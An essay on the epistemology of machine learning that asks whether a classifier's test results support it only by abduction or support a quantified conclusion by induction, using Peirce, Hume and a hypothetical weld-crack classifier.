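# Abduction and induction in justifying a hypothesis learned from a finite sample

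## What it means to learn a hypothesis from a sample

Machine learning here means inferring a general rule from examples. A procedure takes a finite set of cases with their correct answers and returns a rule that gives an answer for every possible case, including unseen ones. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, trace the mathematical theory of such procedures to Russia in the 1960s and say it was motivated partly by the philosophical question of what allows anyone to draw valid conclusions from empirical data. David Hume argued in 1739, and again in 1748, that no chain of reasoning leads from observed cases to unobserved ones. In 1878 the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce divided the inferences that people make anyway into induction and what he later called abduction, and he held that induction is much the stronger. The question matters in practice for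 learned rules, because people who mean to rely on a rule that has passed its tests want to know whether the tests show only that it may be right or support a stronger, quantified conclusion.

### An invented example: cracked welds

In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer wants a program that spots cracked welds in photographs. Each photograph is an *input*. Its *label* is the correct answer, "cracked" or "sound", which an inspector supplies after examining the weld itself. A *hypothesis* is a rule that assigns a label to every photograph the camera could produce. Practitioners more often call it a model, or a classifier when the answers are categories. The engineers give a learning procedure a *training sample* of labelled photographs, and the procedure returns a hypothesis.

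That hypothesis covers far more cases than its evidence does. A greyscale picture of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take about 10^24,082 forms. The classifier assigns a class to each of them, but the inspectors will label only a few thousand.

Before training, the engineers set aside 1,000 labelled photographs as a *test sample*, 900 from plant A and 100 from plant B. The finished classifier mislabels 9 of the photographs from plant A and 11 of those from plant B. That makes 20 errors in 1,000, or 2 per cent.

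A low error count on the training sample doesn't show that a hypothesis will do well on new photographs, because a procedure can get a perfect score by storing each training photograph with its label and calling everything else sound. *Evaluating Hypotheses*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Minnesota Duluth, states that error on the training sample is biased towards optimism, and that an unbiased estimate requires the hypothesis and the sample to be chosen independently of each other. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf illustrate the problem with measurements of the force needed to drag objects of different weights. A wiggly curve can pass through every measured point, while a straight line misses most of them slightly. If the straight line is the true relation, the curve will do badly on new objects despite fitting the training sample perfectly. A separate test sample removes the bias,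 but the error count still depends on which photographs are drawn, so another 1,000 might have produced 14 errors, or 27.

The 2 per cent is a *sample error*, the share of cases in a given sample that the hypothesis gets wrong. What the manufacturer cares about is a *true error*, the probability that the hypothesis is wrong on a new case drawn from a specified distribution. (A distribution, here, fixes how often each sort of photograph turns up and with which label.) Mitchell (1997), in *Evaluating Hypotheses*, the slides to a standard textbook, defines both terms in much this way. For a hypothesis h, a sample S of n labelled cases (x, y) and a distribution D:

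sample error of h on S = (number of cases in S for which h(x) ≠ y) / n

true error of h under D = probability that h(x) ≠ y for a case (x, y) drawn at random from D

In Mitchell's version, each input has a fixed correct label. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, lets the label vary by chance. This suits welds better, because a weld with a crack below the surface and a sound weld can produce the same photograph, and inspectors make mistakes. Even the best possible classifier then has a true error above zero. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf illustrate this with guessing a person's sex from height. If 60 per cent of people 1.70 metres tall are men, any rule will be wrong about at least 40 per cent of people of that height.

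Nobody knows D, so the engineers can't calculate the true error and have to rely on the sample error. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the task of statistical learning theory as working out when error on a sample is a good indication of true error.

The weld classifier also has no single true error, because it has one for photographs from plant A, another for photographs from plant B, and another for each mixture of the two. The sample errors of 9 in 900 (1 per cent) and 11 in 100 (11 per cent) suggest that the true errors for the two plants could be far apart. Which true error matters depends on the *intended application*, the population of photographs on which the manufacturer will use the classifier. Management, rather than the test sample, determines that population by installing the program in both plants, in plant B only, or in a third plant that supplied no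 photographs.

### Peirce's bag of beans

Peirce's example comes from *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis*, the last of six papers he wrote on the logic of science for *Popular Science Monthly*. It consists of three statements, which he called rule, case and result. Any two can serve as premises for the third, and which one is the conclusion determines the kind of inference.

| Inference | Premises | Conclusion |
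|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule: this bag holds only white beans. Case: the handful came out of this bag. | Result: every bean in the handful is white. |
| Induction | Case: the handful came out of this bag. Result: every bean in the handful is white. | Rule: this bag holds only white beans. |
| Abduction | Rule: this bag holds only white beans. Result: every bean in the handful is white. | Case: the handful came out of this bag. |

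If the premises of the deduction are true, its conclusion must be true, but the other two inferences can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. In the induction, someone has taken a handful from the bag, seen only white beans, and drawn a conclusion about the beans still inside. In the abduction, as given in the Project Gutenberg text, Peirce imagines walking into a room with several bags of beans and a handful of white ones on the table. He finds that one of the bags holds only white beans, and he guesses that the handful came from it. The guess would explain what he sees, but a handful from a mixed bag could have looked the same.

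In 1878 Peirce called this last inference "hypothesis", a word that here means the learned rule itself. He thought it was generally, but not always, a weak kind of argument, and that often after making it "we only surmise that it may be so". He classed the belief that Napoleon existed as abductive too, because Napoleon's existence would explain the documents and monuments the belief rests on, and hardly anyone regards that belief as a mere surmise. Peirce later widened both terms, using abduction for the provisional adoption of an explanation for testing and induction for testing in general, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*. But in *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), on FromThePage, he still stood by the 1878 paper's account of how different the three inferences are.

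If two-thirds of a random handful of beans are white, we infer by induction that about two-thirds of the beans in the bag are white. The case must include more than the fact that the handful came from this bag, because someone might have picked the beans for their colour. Peirce wrote the extra condition into his deductive example, in which a single bean is drawn from a bag that is two-thirds white. The beans must be drawn in a way that, in the long run, yields white ones in proportion to their share of the bag. Almost all disputes about tests of learned rules trace back to this condition.

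The same induction can be made with photographs instead of beans. These 1,000 photographs are a random draw from a certain population (case). The classifier mislabels 2 per cent of them (result). So it mislabels about 2 per cent of the population (rule).

An abductive argument can start from the same tests. A classifier whose output depends on the cracks would get nearly all photographs right (rule). This one got 980 of 1,000 right (result). So its output depends on the cracks (case). But suppose that inspectors in plant A chalk a mark beside every suspect weld before it is photographed, and that inspectors in plant B do not. A classifier that responds to chalk would also do well on plant A's photographs. In plant B it would flag nothing, and if 11 of the 100 welds there were cracked, it would make the 11 errors that the engineers counted. The results would then fit the chalk explanation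 rather better than the explanation that the classifier responds to cracks.

The two conclusions differ in content as well as strength. The inductive conclusion includes a number, but it applies only to the population the photographs came from and doesn't explain why the classifier succeeded. The abductive conclusion offers an explanation, which the manufacturer would want before installing the program in a third plant. Peirce wrote that an induction stretched far beyond the observed cases takes on the nature of abduction, and that it deserves little credence unless the extension explains something people observe.

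### Hume's problem

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, Hume asked what supports any step from observed to unobserved cases. Bread has nourished people so far, but does it follow that the next loaf will? Past experience gives certainty only about the objects and period it covered. To extend it, people have to suppose that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Henderson calls the Uniformity Principle in *The Problem of Induction*. Logic alone cannot prove this principle, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Anyone can conceive of trees that flourish in December and decay in June. Experience cannot prove it either, because the fact that the future has resembled the past up to now is a reason to expect more of the same only for someone who already accepts the principle. Hume called this "going in a circle". He concluded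 that no argument underlies such inferences, though he accepted that people make them and thought that only a fool or a madman would dispute the authority of experience.

Suppose we construct a second weld classifier that gives the same answer as the engineers' classifier on every photograph taken so far and the opposite answer on all others. It makes the same errors in training and the same 20 errors in 1,000 tests, but it is wrong on every new photograph that the first gets right. Nobody would install it, yet the labelled photographs are no more evidence against it than against the first. The engineers could point out that earlier classifiers with good test results went on to work well in factories. But that is also a record of past cases, and it fits equally well with a rule that good test results predicted good performance until now and will predict bad performance from now on.

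### The i.i.d. assumption

To reason from a sample to unseen cases, learning theorists assume that all cases, past and future, come independently from one unchanging distribution. This is the *i.i.d. assumption* (for "independent and identically distributed"). For example, someone repeatedly shakes a large drum of labelled photographs, takes one out, records it and puts it back. The draws are independent because earlier draws don't affect later ones, and they are identically distributed because the contents of the drum stay the same. The training sample, the test sample and the photographs that the classifier will meet in use must all come from the same drum.

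As von Luxburg and Schölkopf stress, the theory places no restriction on what the drum contains, and the learner need not know its contents. But the theory does assume that each example is drawn independently from the same drum. They think it safe to treat a large collection of handwritten digits from many different people as an independent sample of all handwritten digits, but give drug discovery as a counterexample. Finding out whether a chemical compound would make a useful drug takes expensive laboratory work, so chemists carefully choose which few compounds to test, and the labelled compounds are far from a random sample. The weld photographs could also violate the assumption. Twenty photographs of one seam, taken seconds apart, are not twenty independent cases, and a new lamp over the welding line changes the contents of the drum.

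Given this assumption, the sample error is informative about the true error. Sterkenburg points to the law of large numbers, by which the sample error of a hypothesis fixed in advance converges in probability to its true error as the sample grows. The true error here is the error for the drum from which the sample came. If the manufacturer's 1,000 photographs are an i.i.d. sample of anything, they are a sample from a drum in which about nine photographs in ten are from plant A, and the 2 per cent is an estimate for that mixture.

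The i.i.d. assumption resembles the principle that Hume said nobody could prove. Sterkenburg calls it a kind of "uniformity of nature" assumption and adds that the problem of induction remains even so. In *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, Kim and Kang (2026) argue that no finite record entails the assumption, that it can therefore enter an argument only as an axiom, and that a machine which relies on it has not learned the true probability. The last claim depends on their strict definition of learning, which requires a formal derivation from the recorded data. The first claim is Hume's and is much harder to dispute. Sterkenburg also reports that statisticians disagree about whether the assumption is realistic. Peter Grünwald considers it one of the few modelling assumptions that may actually hold in some situations, while Glenn Shafer is more sceptical.

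The classifier got 980 of 1,000 test photographs right, and the manufacturer must decide whether this shows only that the classifier may be reliable or that it is reliable with a stated probability. Some writers support the stronger conclusion by citing the guarantees that learning theorists call "probably approximately correct" (PAC). Anyone who claims such a probability has to say what it is a probability of and which photographs it covers. These could be the nine-to-one mixture in the test sample, the photographs from plant B, where the classifier got 11 in 100 wrong, or photographs from a plant whose welds no one has photographed yet.

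## The view that tests support a hypothesis by abduction

Someone who doubts that any such probability exists may still think that the test results give the hypothesis some support. On the weak version of the abductive view, 980 correct answers in 1,000 are a reason to suspect that the classifier is reliable, but they justify concluding only that it may be. On the strong version, the manufacturer may conclude that the classifier is reliable, or probably is, if its reliability explains the results better than anything else does.

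### Peirce's schema of 1903

Peirce stated the form of abduction in his Harvard lectures of 1903. Someone observes a surprising fact, C. If some hypothesis A were true, C would be a matter of course, so there is reason to suspect that A is true. For the welds, C could be the 980 correct answers and A the hypothesis that the classifier's output depends on the cracks. In the same lectures, Peirce said that deduction proves that something must be so, induction shows that something actually is operative, and abduction suggests only that something may be.

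Paavola (2005), in *Peircean abduction*, matches this schema to the bean argument of 1878. The surprising fact corresponds to the white beans on the table, the conditional to the rule about the bag, and the suspicion to the guess that the beans came from the bag. Peirce hardly changed the form of abduction after 1878, but he did change its role in inquiry. Until about 1890 he treated it as weak evidence for its conclusion. Afterwards he treated it as the first stage of inquiry, in which someone thinks of a hypothesis and takes it up. The inquirer then deduces consequences from the hypothesis and checks them by observation. Peirce now called this checking "induction". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, the verdict on the hypothesis depends on how many of those consequences the inquirer has verified.

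Around 1910 Peirce admitted in a letter that he had more or less mixed up hypothesis and induction in almost everything he had printed before the turn of the century. In his eighth Lowell lecture, available on FromThePage, he also said that one of his old accounts of induction held strictly only for the highest kind of induction, and that another, from 1892, recognised only an inferior kind.

Peirce therefore gives little support to the weak version. In his later terms, the manufacturer's 1,000 tests are an induction, and he thought induction could show what is actually the case. Defenders of the weak version hold that passed tests alone show only that the hypothesis "may hold". They apply his schema for abduction to testing, a stage of inquiry he had assigned to induction.

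Scholars also disagree about what Peirce thought abduction was for. Mohammadian's *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy* follows a 2008 paper by McKaughan in distinguishing three readings. Abduction could be a way to come up with explanations, to decide which explanation to test next, or to justify calling an explanation probably true.

In 1958 Harry Frankfurt raised an objection to the reading on which abduction produces new explanations. The hypothesis A already appears in the schema's second premise, so someone must have thought of it before drawing the conclusion. Peirce attributed the ability to think of hypotheses to instinct. He argued that trillions of hypotheses would fit a physicist's odd result, including the influence of the planets or a word spoken by the dowager empress of China, yet physicists come close to the truth within a dozen guesses. Paavola retells Peirce's story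 of a watch stolen on a boat trip. Peirce chatted to each of the waiters, found no clue, picked one anyway and turned out to be right. He told the detective that he had no reason whatever for his choice, so although it may have been good guessing, it is hard to call it an inference.

On the ranking reading, the main consideration is how much time and effort it takes to test a hypothesis. Mohammadian's example is the radio noise that Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson picked up from empty sky in 1964 and 1965, which turned out to be radiation left over from the Big Bang. They could check whether New York was the source by turning the antenna towards the city, so that hypothesis was worth testing first. Removing the pigeons that had nested in the antenna took more work, and ruling out a recent nuclear test took long observation. For Peirce, a high rank meant that a hypothesis was easy to test and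 did not indicate how close it was to the truth. But the schema doesn't mention ease of testing. "I will get a million dollars for writing this paper" fits the schema, because it would make the writing of the paper a matter of course, but nobody should spend time investigating it.

Mohammadian defends a reading of abduction that combines generating hypotheses and ranking them. Like McKaughan, he rejects the reading on which abduction justifies a hypothesis. If the two are right, Peirce's abduction describes how a learning procedure comes up with a classifier, or how engineers choose one of several classifiers for an expensive trial, but not what the engineers may conclude from the trial. Concluding that a hypothesis "may hold" because it passed its tests would then need some other justification.

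### What 100 labelled inputs leave open

It can come from a count. Suppose the engineers reduce each photograph to ten yes/no features, such as whether it shows a dark line or a chalk mark. Ten features give 2^10 = 1,024 possible inputs. A hypothesis labels each input "cracked" or "sound", so there are 2^1,024 hypotheses. Assume that every input has one correct label and that the inspectors supply it for 100 different inputs. The hypotheses that fit all 100 labels can differ in any way on the other 924 inputs, so their number is

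2^1,024 / 2^100 = 2^924, or about 1.4 × 10^278.

Half of these hypotheses classify any given unlabelled input as cracked and half as sound. More labels reduce the number of hypotheses but don't change the even split.

| Inputs labelled | Hypotheses that fit every label | Share calling a given unlabelled input cracked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2^1,024 | one half |
| 100 | 2^924 | one half |
| 200 | 2^824 | one half |
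| 1,023 | 2 | one half |

It makes no difference whether the engineers use the labels for training or for testing. If a procedure learns a hypothesis from 100 inputs and the hypothesis then passes tests on 100 more, 2^824 hypotheses fit all 200 labels equally well. One of them is the contrary classifier from the discussion of Hume, which gives the opposite answer on every unseen input. Requiring only approximate correctness doesn't help either. Of the 2^924 hypotheses that fit the first 100 labels, only about one in 10^149 agrees with the learned one on at least 90 per cent of the remaining inputs.

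The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that the learned hypothesis is no better than a coin toss on new inputs. That would follow if all the surviving hypotheses were equally probable, and the count gives no reason to think they are. The count also leaves out how the engineers chose the 100 inputs, which is central to Peirce's rules of sampling. It does show that the labels and logic alone don't favour any surviving hypothesis over another, so anyone who prefers one must be relying on something else.

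Peirce faced the same surplus, with trillions of possible hypotheses, and he appealed to insight to narrow them down. He said this insight was wrong more often than right, though not overwhelmingly so. A learning procedure has no such insight, and its designers decide, knowingly or not, which hypotheses it will prefer.

### Learning without induction

Datteri, Hosni and Tamburrini (2005), in *Machine Learning from Examples*, base their argument on those design decisions. They were answering the philosopher Donald Gillies, who had argued that learning programs make Karl Popper's rejection of induction untenable. They take the inductive claim to be that any hypothesis that fits a large enough training sample well will also do well on unobserved cases, and they deny that anyone has justified this claim.

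Datteri and colleagues' main example is ID3, Ross Quinlan's procedure for learning decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about an input's features that ends in a yes or a no. ID3 puts the features that best separate the positive from the negative training examples near the top, and it stops growing the tree as soon as the tree accounts for the sample. It therefore favours informative features and short trees. If chalk marks happen to separate cracked from sound welds in the training sample, ID3 will put "is there chalk?" near the top, whether or not chalk has anything to do with cracks. This is an example of overfitting, which reduced the accuracy of ID3's trees by 10 to 25 per cent on most of the five noisy learning tasks in an experiment they cite. A larger sample may not solve the problem, because it can bring in more noise and coincidences. The sample also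 has to be representative, and they regard the belief that it is representative as a conjecture.

Practitioners often prune an overfitted tree by checking its branches against a separate validation set and cutting those that don't help. Datteri and colleagues reply that anyone who trusts the pruned tree must conjecture that the validation set is more representative than the training sample, and a sceptic can question that conjecture too. They doubt that anyone could state what makes a set of examples representative and then check for it. Experts can usually pick out good examples of a concept, but they often can't say how, and people turn to machine learning in just those cases. ID3's past successes don't help either, because anyone who expects them to continue is already relying on induction.

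The reply about pruning is weaker than the rest. A validation set is useful because the procedure didn't build the tree to fit it, so coincidences in the training sample are unlikely to recur there. It doesn't have to be more representative than the training sample. But Datteri and colleagues are right that pruning would not settle the chalk question if both samples were unrepresentative in the same way, for instance if every photograph came from a plant that uses chalk.

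In their own account, however, learning is deductive rather than abductive. Following a standard definition, they treat the designers' preferences as a set of assumptions B, chosen so that the label the program gives to a new input x follows logically from B, the training sample and x. If the label turns out to be wrong, either B or the training sample needs revision. Until then, one may provisionally keep both. This is trial and error in Popper's style, and it lets one conclude little more than that a classifier that has passed all its tests "may hold".

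A robot they discuss shows how much B can contain. Its designers wanted it to learn to navigate "assuming no knowledge of the world". It adjusts the weights of three behaviours (heading for the goal, avoiding obstacles and moving at random) according to how well it is doing. When it is stuck among obstacles, it could raise the weights for avoidance and random movement, which gets it around a cluster of obstacles. But where obstacles are spread evenly with narrow gaps, that makes every gap look blocked, and the robot does better by lowering the weight for avoidance and squeezing through. Whoever programs the adjustment has to choose between the two, and so has to assume something about the terrain.

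Sapir (2022), in *Theory of Machine Learning with Limited Data*, also denies that learning is induction, but she does call it abduction. She objects that a limited sample doesn't entitle people who apply machine learning to assume that probabilities exist, or even that there is an infinite population. She says statistical theorists prove their results by letting the training sample grow without limit, which doesn't help people who have one finite sample and an urgent decision to make.

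Sapir also argues from how learning proceeds. Someone who makes an induction starts with a known property of some objects and extends it to the rest, whereas a learner starts with observations and has to find the property. This describes training but not testing. By the time of testing, the hypothesis already exists, and the engineers ask whether its success on 1,000 photographs extends to others, which is an induction by Sapir's definition.

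Sapir's paper centres on a formal account of explanation. She proposes that a good explanation gives close outputs for close inputs when the observed cases and the hypothesis's own answers are taken together. To score a hypothesis, one pairs up instances, measures how far apart the outputs in each pair are, and combines the differences into a single number. The learner picks the hypothesis with the best score. In the nearest-neighbour method, for example, the k labelled photographs most similar to a new one decide its label by majority. Sapir treats "cracked" and "sound" as rival explanations of those k labels, and the method picks the one with fewer errors. She argues that all 14 popular procedures she tried fit this pattern and conjectures that all learning algorithms do.

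This breadth weakens her account. The simplest scoring rule she allows compares each training label with the hypothesis's output for the same input and averages the differences. With yes/no labels, that average is the sample error. The procedure that merely memorises its training photographs gets a perfect score, so it would qualify as explaining its sample perfectly. Sapir acknowledges that criteria which ignore nearby inputs tend to overfit, and she gives logistic regression, a common statistical classifier, as an example. But she still counts logistic regression as abductive, so her use of the term covers procedures that ignore her own test of a good explanation.

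Sapir also relies on probability. Her own nearest-neighbour method chooses k with Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem that limits how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the underlying probability. If p is the share of cracked welds among the k neighbours, the method chooses the k that makes 2 × exp(−2k(p − 0.5)²) smallest. Five neighbours that are all cracked give 0.16. Twenty neighbours of which 16 are cracked give 0.05, so the method chooses the twenty. Sapir reads this number as an upper limit on the probability of having picked the wrong majority. That reading requires an underlying probability, which she said a limited sample doesn't entitle anyone to assume. Another problem is that the inequality covers a k fixed in advance, not the best-looking k of many. But it does hold for a sample of any finite size, which undercuts her claim that statistical results require endless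 data.

By contrast, Ratti's *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction* describes machine learning as inductive, because anyone who uses it to predict must assume that the world will not change drastically. The disagreement is partly about words, since Sapir classifies learning by where the hypothesis comes from, and Ratti by what people have to assume when they rely on it. Ratti's question is more pressing here because the manufacturer has to decide whether to rely on the classifier, and relying on it requires that assumption whether or not we call it induction.

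### Inference to the best explanation

Defenders of the strong version prefer one of the surviving hypotheses because it explains more. Gilbert Harman named this "inference to the best explanation" in 1965. In his account, one infers that a hypothesis is true from the premise that it would explain the evidence better than any other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Peirce never mentions a *best* explanation in his writings on abduction, although the idea is crucial to all recent work on the subject. Scientists reasoned this way long before 1965. Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, gives the example of Darwin's upland geese, which have webbed feet but rarely go near water. Descent from aquatic geese explains the feet, while separate creation leaves them puzzling. Darwin wrote that a false theory could hardly explain so many facts so well.

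If 11 of the welds in plant B were cracked, the chalk explanation accounts for the higher error rate there by itself, while the crack explanation needs a further reason, such as poor lighting. The manufacturer can then apply Harman's rule to the tests and favour the chalk explanation.

Harman listed simplicity and plausibility among the things that make one explanation better than another, but said he would not go into the problem. Peter Lipton, whose 2004 monograph is the standard defence, saw that "infer the likeliest explanation" would be empty advice, since it amounts to telling people to believe what is probably true. He proposed that they infer the *loveliest* explanation, meaning the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. He thought that loveliness is a guide to likelihood. His marks of a lovely explanation include mechanism, precision, scope and simplicity. These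 can conflict, and Norton complains that nobody has said how to weigh such criteria against each other.

Bas van Fraassen made the best-known objection in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). People can only compare the explanations they have thought of, and the best of those may be the best of a bad lot. To conclude that it is probably true, they must already believe that the truth is probably among the explanations they are comparing. In the weld tests, suppose the engineers consider only cracks and chalk, but the classifier calls every weld sound, and 9 of the 900 welds from plant A and 11 of the 100 from plant B were cracked. The classifier would make the same 20 errors that the engineers counted, with the same split between the plants, and neither of their explanations would be right. They could discover this quickly by looking for any photograph that it had labelled "cracked", but only if the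 possibility occurred to them. Scientists may not think of the right possibility, and Norton cites Kyle Stanford's 2006 account of this problem of "unconceived alternatives".

One reply, which Peirce held, is that people are naturally good at thinking of the right explanations. But he estimated that their guesses are wrong more often than right, so this ability is too weak to support "probably true". Lipton added the condition that the best explanation must also be good enough, which blocks inferences to obviously poor explanations. It wouldn't have blocked the chalk explanation, which fits every count but is false in the case just described.

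Lipton's more ambitious reply is that scientists rank theories with the help of background theories, which must be roughly true if the rankings are reliable. Scientists accepted those background theories through earlier comparisons of the same kind, so at least some of the earlier sets of candidate theories must have contained the truth. The argument will persuade only someone who already grants that the rankings are reliable, and it works best for mature sciences with a long record. It is little help with the welds, because the engineers' background beliefs about cameras and chalk could all be true without giving them a complete list of the ways a classifier could score 980.

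The objection disappears where the list is known to be complete. This is sometimes so in machine learning, because the designers choose the *hypothesis class*, the set of hypotheses from which the procedure may choose. With ten yes/no features they could include all 2^1,024 hypotheses, and if every input has one correct label, the true hypothesis is certainly among them. But 100 labels would then leave 2^924 hypotheses that fit them all perfectly. A smaller class makes the hypotheses easier to rank but a bad lot more likely. Suppose the designers allow only 20 hypotheses, two for each feature, where one classifies a weld as cracked exactly when the feature is present and the other exactly when it is absent. Then 100 labels will probably single out one as the best fit, but the true hypothesis may well not be among the 20.

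Learned rules have an advantage over scientific theories here because their test scores can reveal a bad lot. If the best of the 20 hypotheses gets only 70 of 100 test photographs right, the engineers can see that the whole lot was bad. A classifier that gets 98 per cent right may be good enough to install even if it is strictly false as an account of which inputs are cracked. The bad-lot objection therefore weakens an explanation of the classifier's success much more than it weakens a claim about its success rate.

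Norton's doubt is more basic. He examined standard scientific examples to find out what gives a good explanation its evidential force, and reports that he couldn't find it. In his cases, the favoured theory won because its rivals either contradicted the evidence or required extra assumptions for which there was no evidence, which he calls an "evidential debt". To conclude that the theory is true, and not just better than these rivals, scientists must presume that no unconsidered theory could do better. He finds that they often leave this presumption unstated.

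Norton's clearest case is Ignaz Semmelweis, whom Lipton used as his one extended example. In the 1840s, one division of a Vienna maternity hospital lost far more women to childbed fever than the other. Semmelweis suspected that doctors were carrying matter from autopsies on their hands and had them wash in chloride of lime, after which the division's mortality fell below the second division's. Norton points out that this is John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which one changes a single circumstance and, if the effect goes away, concludes that the circumstance was the cause. Semmelweis didn't need to judge which explanation was loveliest. The engineers could do the same by wiping off the chalk in plant A and photographing the same welds again. If the classifier now misses the cracks, it was responding to the chalk.

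Norton may have redescribed explanation more than he has removed it. Counting unsupported assumptions against a theory looks a lot like preferring the less ad hoc explanation, a criterion Harman listed in 1965. Norton partly concedes this by allowing that someone might regard such comparisons as a thin account of explanation. Still, the chalk experiment would convince people who disagree about what an explanation is, and hardly anyone who could do the experiment would accept the chalk explanation on its loveliness alone.

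### Whether a classifier explains its sample

The abductive view assumes that a learned hypothesis can explain the data, but it is not obvious that a weld classifier explains any of its labels. Suppose the classifier labels a photograph "cracked", and so does the inspector. The crack caused both the photograph's appearance and the inspector's label. On the causal account of explanation that Lipton preferred, a classifier that predicts the label from the appearance therefore doesn't explain it, just as a falling barometer doesn't explain a storm. The classifier may still be excellent at identifying cracks.

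According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, virtually no philosopher of science now thinks that a hypothesis explains a fact merely because the fact follows from it. A defender could still answer that explaining means fitting the facts under a general rule, which the classifier is, but then the memorising procedure explains its training sample too.

Boon (2020), in *How scientists are brought back into science*, argues that machine learning is useful for prediction and classification but doesn't provide the comprehensible knowledge people need to analyse problems or design interventions. Norelli, Votsis and Williamson (2024), in *The Interplay of Data, Models, and Theories in Machine Learning*, hold that theoretically grounded models obtained from data can explain data. The two positions are compatible if some learned models are easier to understand than others. An engineer might learn something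 about cracks from a short decision tree based on the length and depth of a dark line, but probably not from a network with millions of weights, at least until someone works out what it responds to.

The stronger candidate for an abductive conclusion is a hypothesis about the classifier. "Its output depends on the cracks" would explain why it did well, and the chalk experiment can test it. If the test photographs are a random draw, "Its true error is about 2 per cent" would also make the test result a matter of course in Peirce's sense. But so would a true error of 1.5 or 2.5 per cent, since the expected number of errors in 1,000 would be about 15 or 25, and 20 would be unsurprising in either case. For each of these figures, Peirce's schema gives a reason to suspect that it is true, and none is a lovelier explanation than the others. To say which figures the 20 errors rule out, the engineers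 need to know how the test photographs were selected.

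## The view that a fair sample supports a quantified conclusion

If the 1,000 test photographs are drawn at random from some population, the engineers can reject, with 95 per cent confidence, a true error of 3 per cent for that population, but not one of 2.5 or 1.5 per cent. The calculation is short, but it is valid only if the engineers follow rules about how they pick the test photographs and when they settle on the hypothesis. Peirce had worked out those rules by 1908.

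### Peirce's induction from a sample

In *A Theory of Probable Inference* (1883), Peirce described induction as drawing many things at random from a class, finding that a proportion p of them have some character, and concluding that "probably and approximately" the same proportion of the whole class has it. Learning theorists adopted the phrase "probably approximately correct" about a century later. In the weld case, the class is a population of photographs, and the character is being misclassified.

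Peirce obtained this inference by turning a deduction round. Suppose that a proportion r of a class has the character. The probability that n independent random draws include exactly m things with the character is

n! / (m! × (n − m)!) × r^m × (1 − r)^(n − m)

This is the binomial formula, and for large n it makes a large difference between the proportions in the sample and the class improbable. The deduction runs from the class to the sample, but because closeness is symmetric, one can also argue from the sample to the class. Peirce thought the two inferences equally valid, except in how further draws affect them after an unusual sample. Further draws will eventually bear out the deduction's prediction, but they will force a change in the induction's conclusion. He therefore attached the probability to the method, as the frequency with which it leads to approximately true conclusions, and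 not to any single conclusion. This distinction matters when asking how probable a particular hypothesis is.

In *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903), Peirce said that random selection from a finite collection, where it is possible, gives far more certainty than any other kind of induction. But its conclusion is always about a proportion. The engineers could not conclude that the classifier never errs, even from 1,000 correct answers in 1,000. In a draft of *A Neglected Argument* (1908), Peirce called the step from "no known instance" to "no instances" crude induction, the weakest of arguments. Scientists once reasoned this way that no stones fall from the sky, and they had to give up the belief near the end of the eighteenth century.

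The binomial formula holds only for random, independent draws. Peirce required a method of drawing that, repeated indefinitely, would produce any one set of cases as often as any other set of the same size. Because people find it hard to choose without preference, he suggested numbering the objects and picking them with a roulette wheel. He thought approximate randomness was enough, and in *§16. Reasoning from Samples* he counted thirty throws of a die as an approximately random sample of all its throws.

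Peirce also worked out how much a moderate lapse from fair sampling would matter. Suppose that the engineers unwittingly favour half of the population, so that each photograph in that half is twice as likely to enter the sample. The favoured half then supplies two-thirds of the sample. If all the errors are in the favoured half, a sample error of 2 per cent means an error of 3 per cent in that half and 1.5 per cent overall. If they are all in the neglected half, it means 6 per cent in that half and 3 per cent overall. Peirce said that such a lapse hardly matters when the proportion is close to 0 or 1. That is reasonable for accuracy, which stays between 97 and 98.5 per cent, but the overall error could be half as large again as the sample error. With a preference of nine to one, it could be as high as 10 per cent.

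Such arithmetic is impossible if part of the class can't enter the sample. Peirce's example is a mine, where prospectors can sample only the ore near the surface before digging. He considered simple induction from that ore to the deeper ore worthless.

### Deciding in advance what to count

Peirce's second requirement was *predesignation*, which means that whoever draws the sample must decide beforehand which character to count and how many cases to draw. To show why, he took the first five poets in a biographical dictionary, who died at 48, 76, 84, 48 and 45. In each age, the difference between the two digits leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. Nobody would expect the next poet's age to fit this pattern. Peirce argued that any handful of objects shares some peculiarity that a sufficiently ingenious person can find, so finding one after drawing the sample is no evidence about the rest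 of the class.

The labels and the hypothesis are the same whether someone thought of the hypothesis before the test or after it, but the order matters because a good score supports a hypothesis only if a bad one would probably have done worse. Someone who picks the hypothesis to fit the results will get a good score however bad the hypothesis is. The contrary classifier from the discussion of Hume's problem is an example, because building it requires knowing which photographs are in the test. If its inventor had committed to the opposite answer on everything outside the training sample, it would have made 980 errors in the same 1,000 tests.

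Peirce found a real violation in the work of the chemist Lyon Playfair. Diamond, graphite and charcoal have specific gravities of 3.48, 2.29 and 1.88, and Playfair noticed that these are close to the square, cube and fourth roots of 12, the atomic weight of carbon. He proposed a similar law for other elements, but changed the formula to fit silicon and again to fit boron. Peirce counted only the eight specific gravities for which Playfair had fixed the formula in advance, and it held for four of them. Peirce then paired each element's specific gravity with the atomic weight of a different element, and the formula fitted about as often as before, so the original agreement was no better than chance.

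Mayo (2013), in *(Part 2) Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*, connects predesignation with the error rates of modern statistical tests. In her example, researchers who want to show the benefits of hormone replacement therapy search 20 factors for one on which treated women do better. They then test that factor on the same data, at a level that should give a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time. If the treatment does nothing and the factors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Engineers who try 20 classifiers on the test photographs and report the best one run a similar risk.

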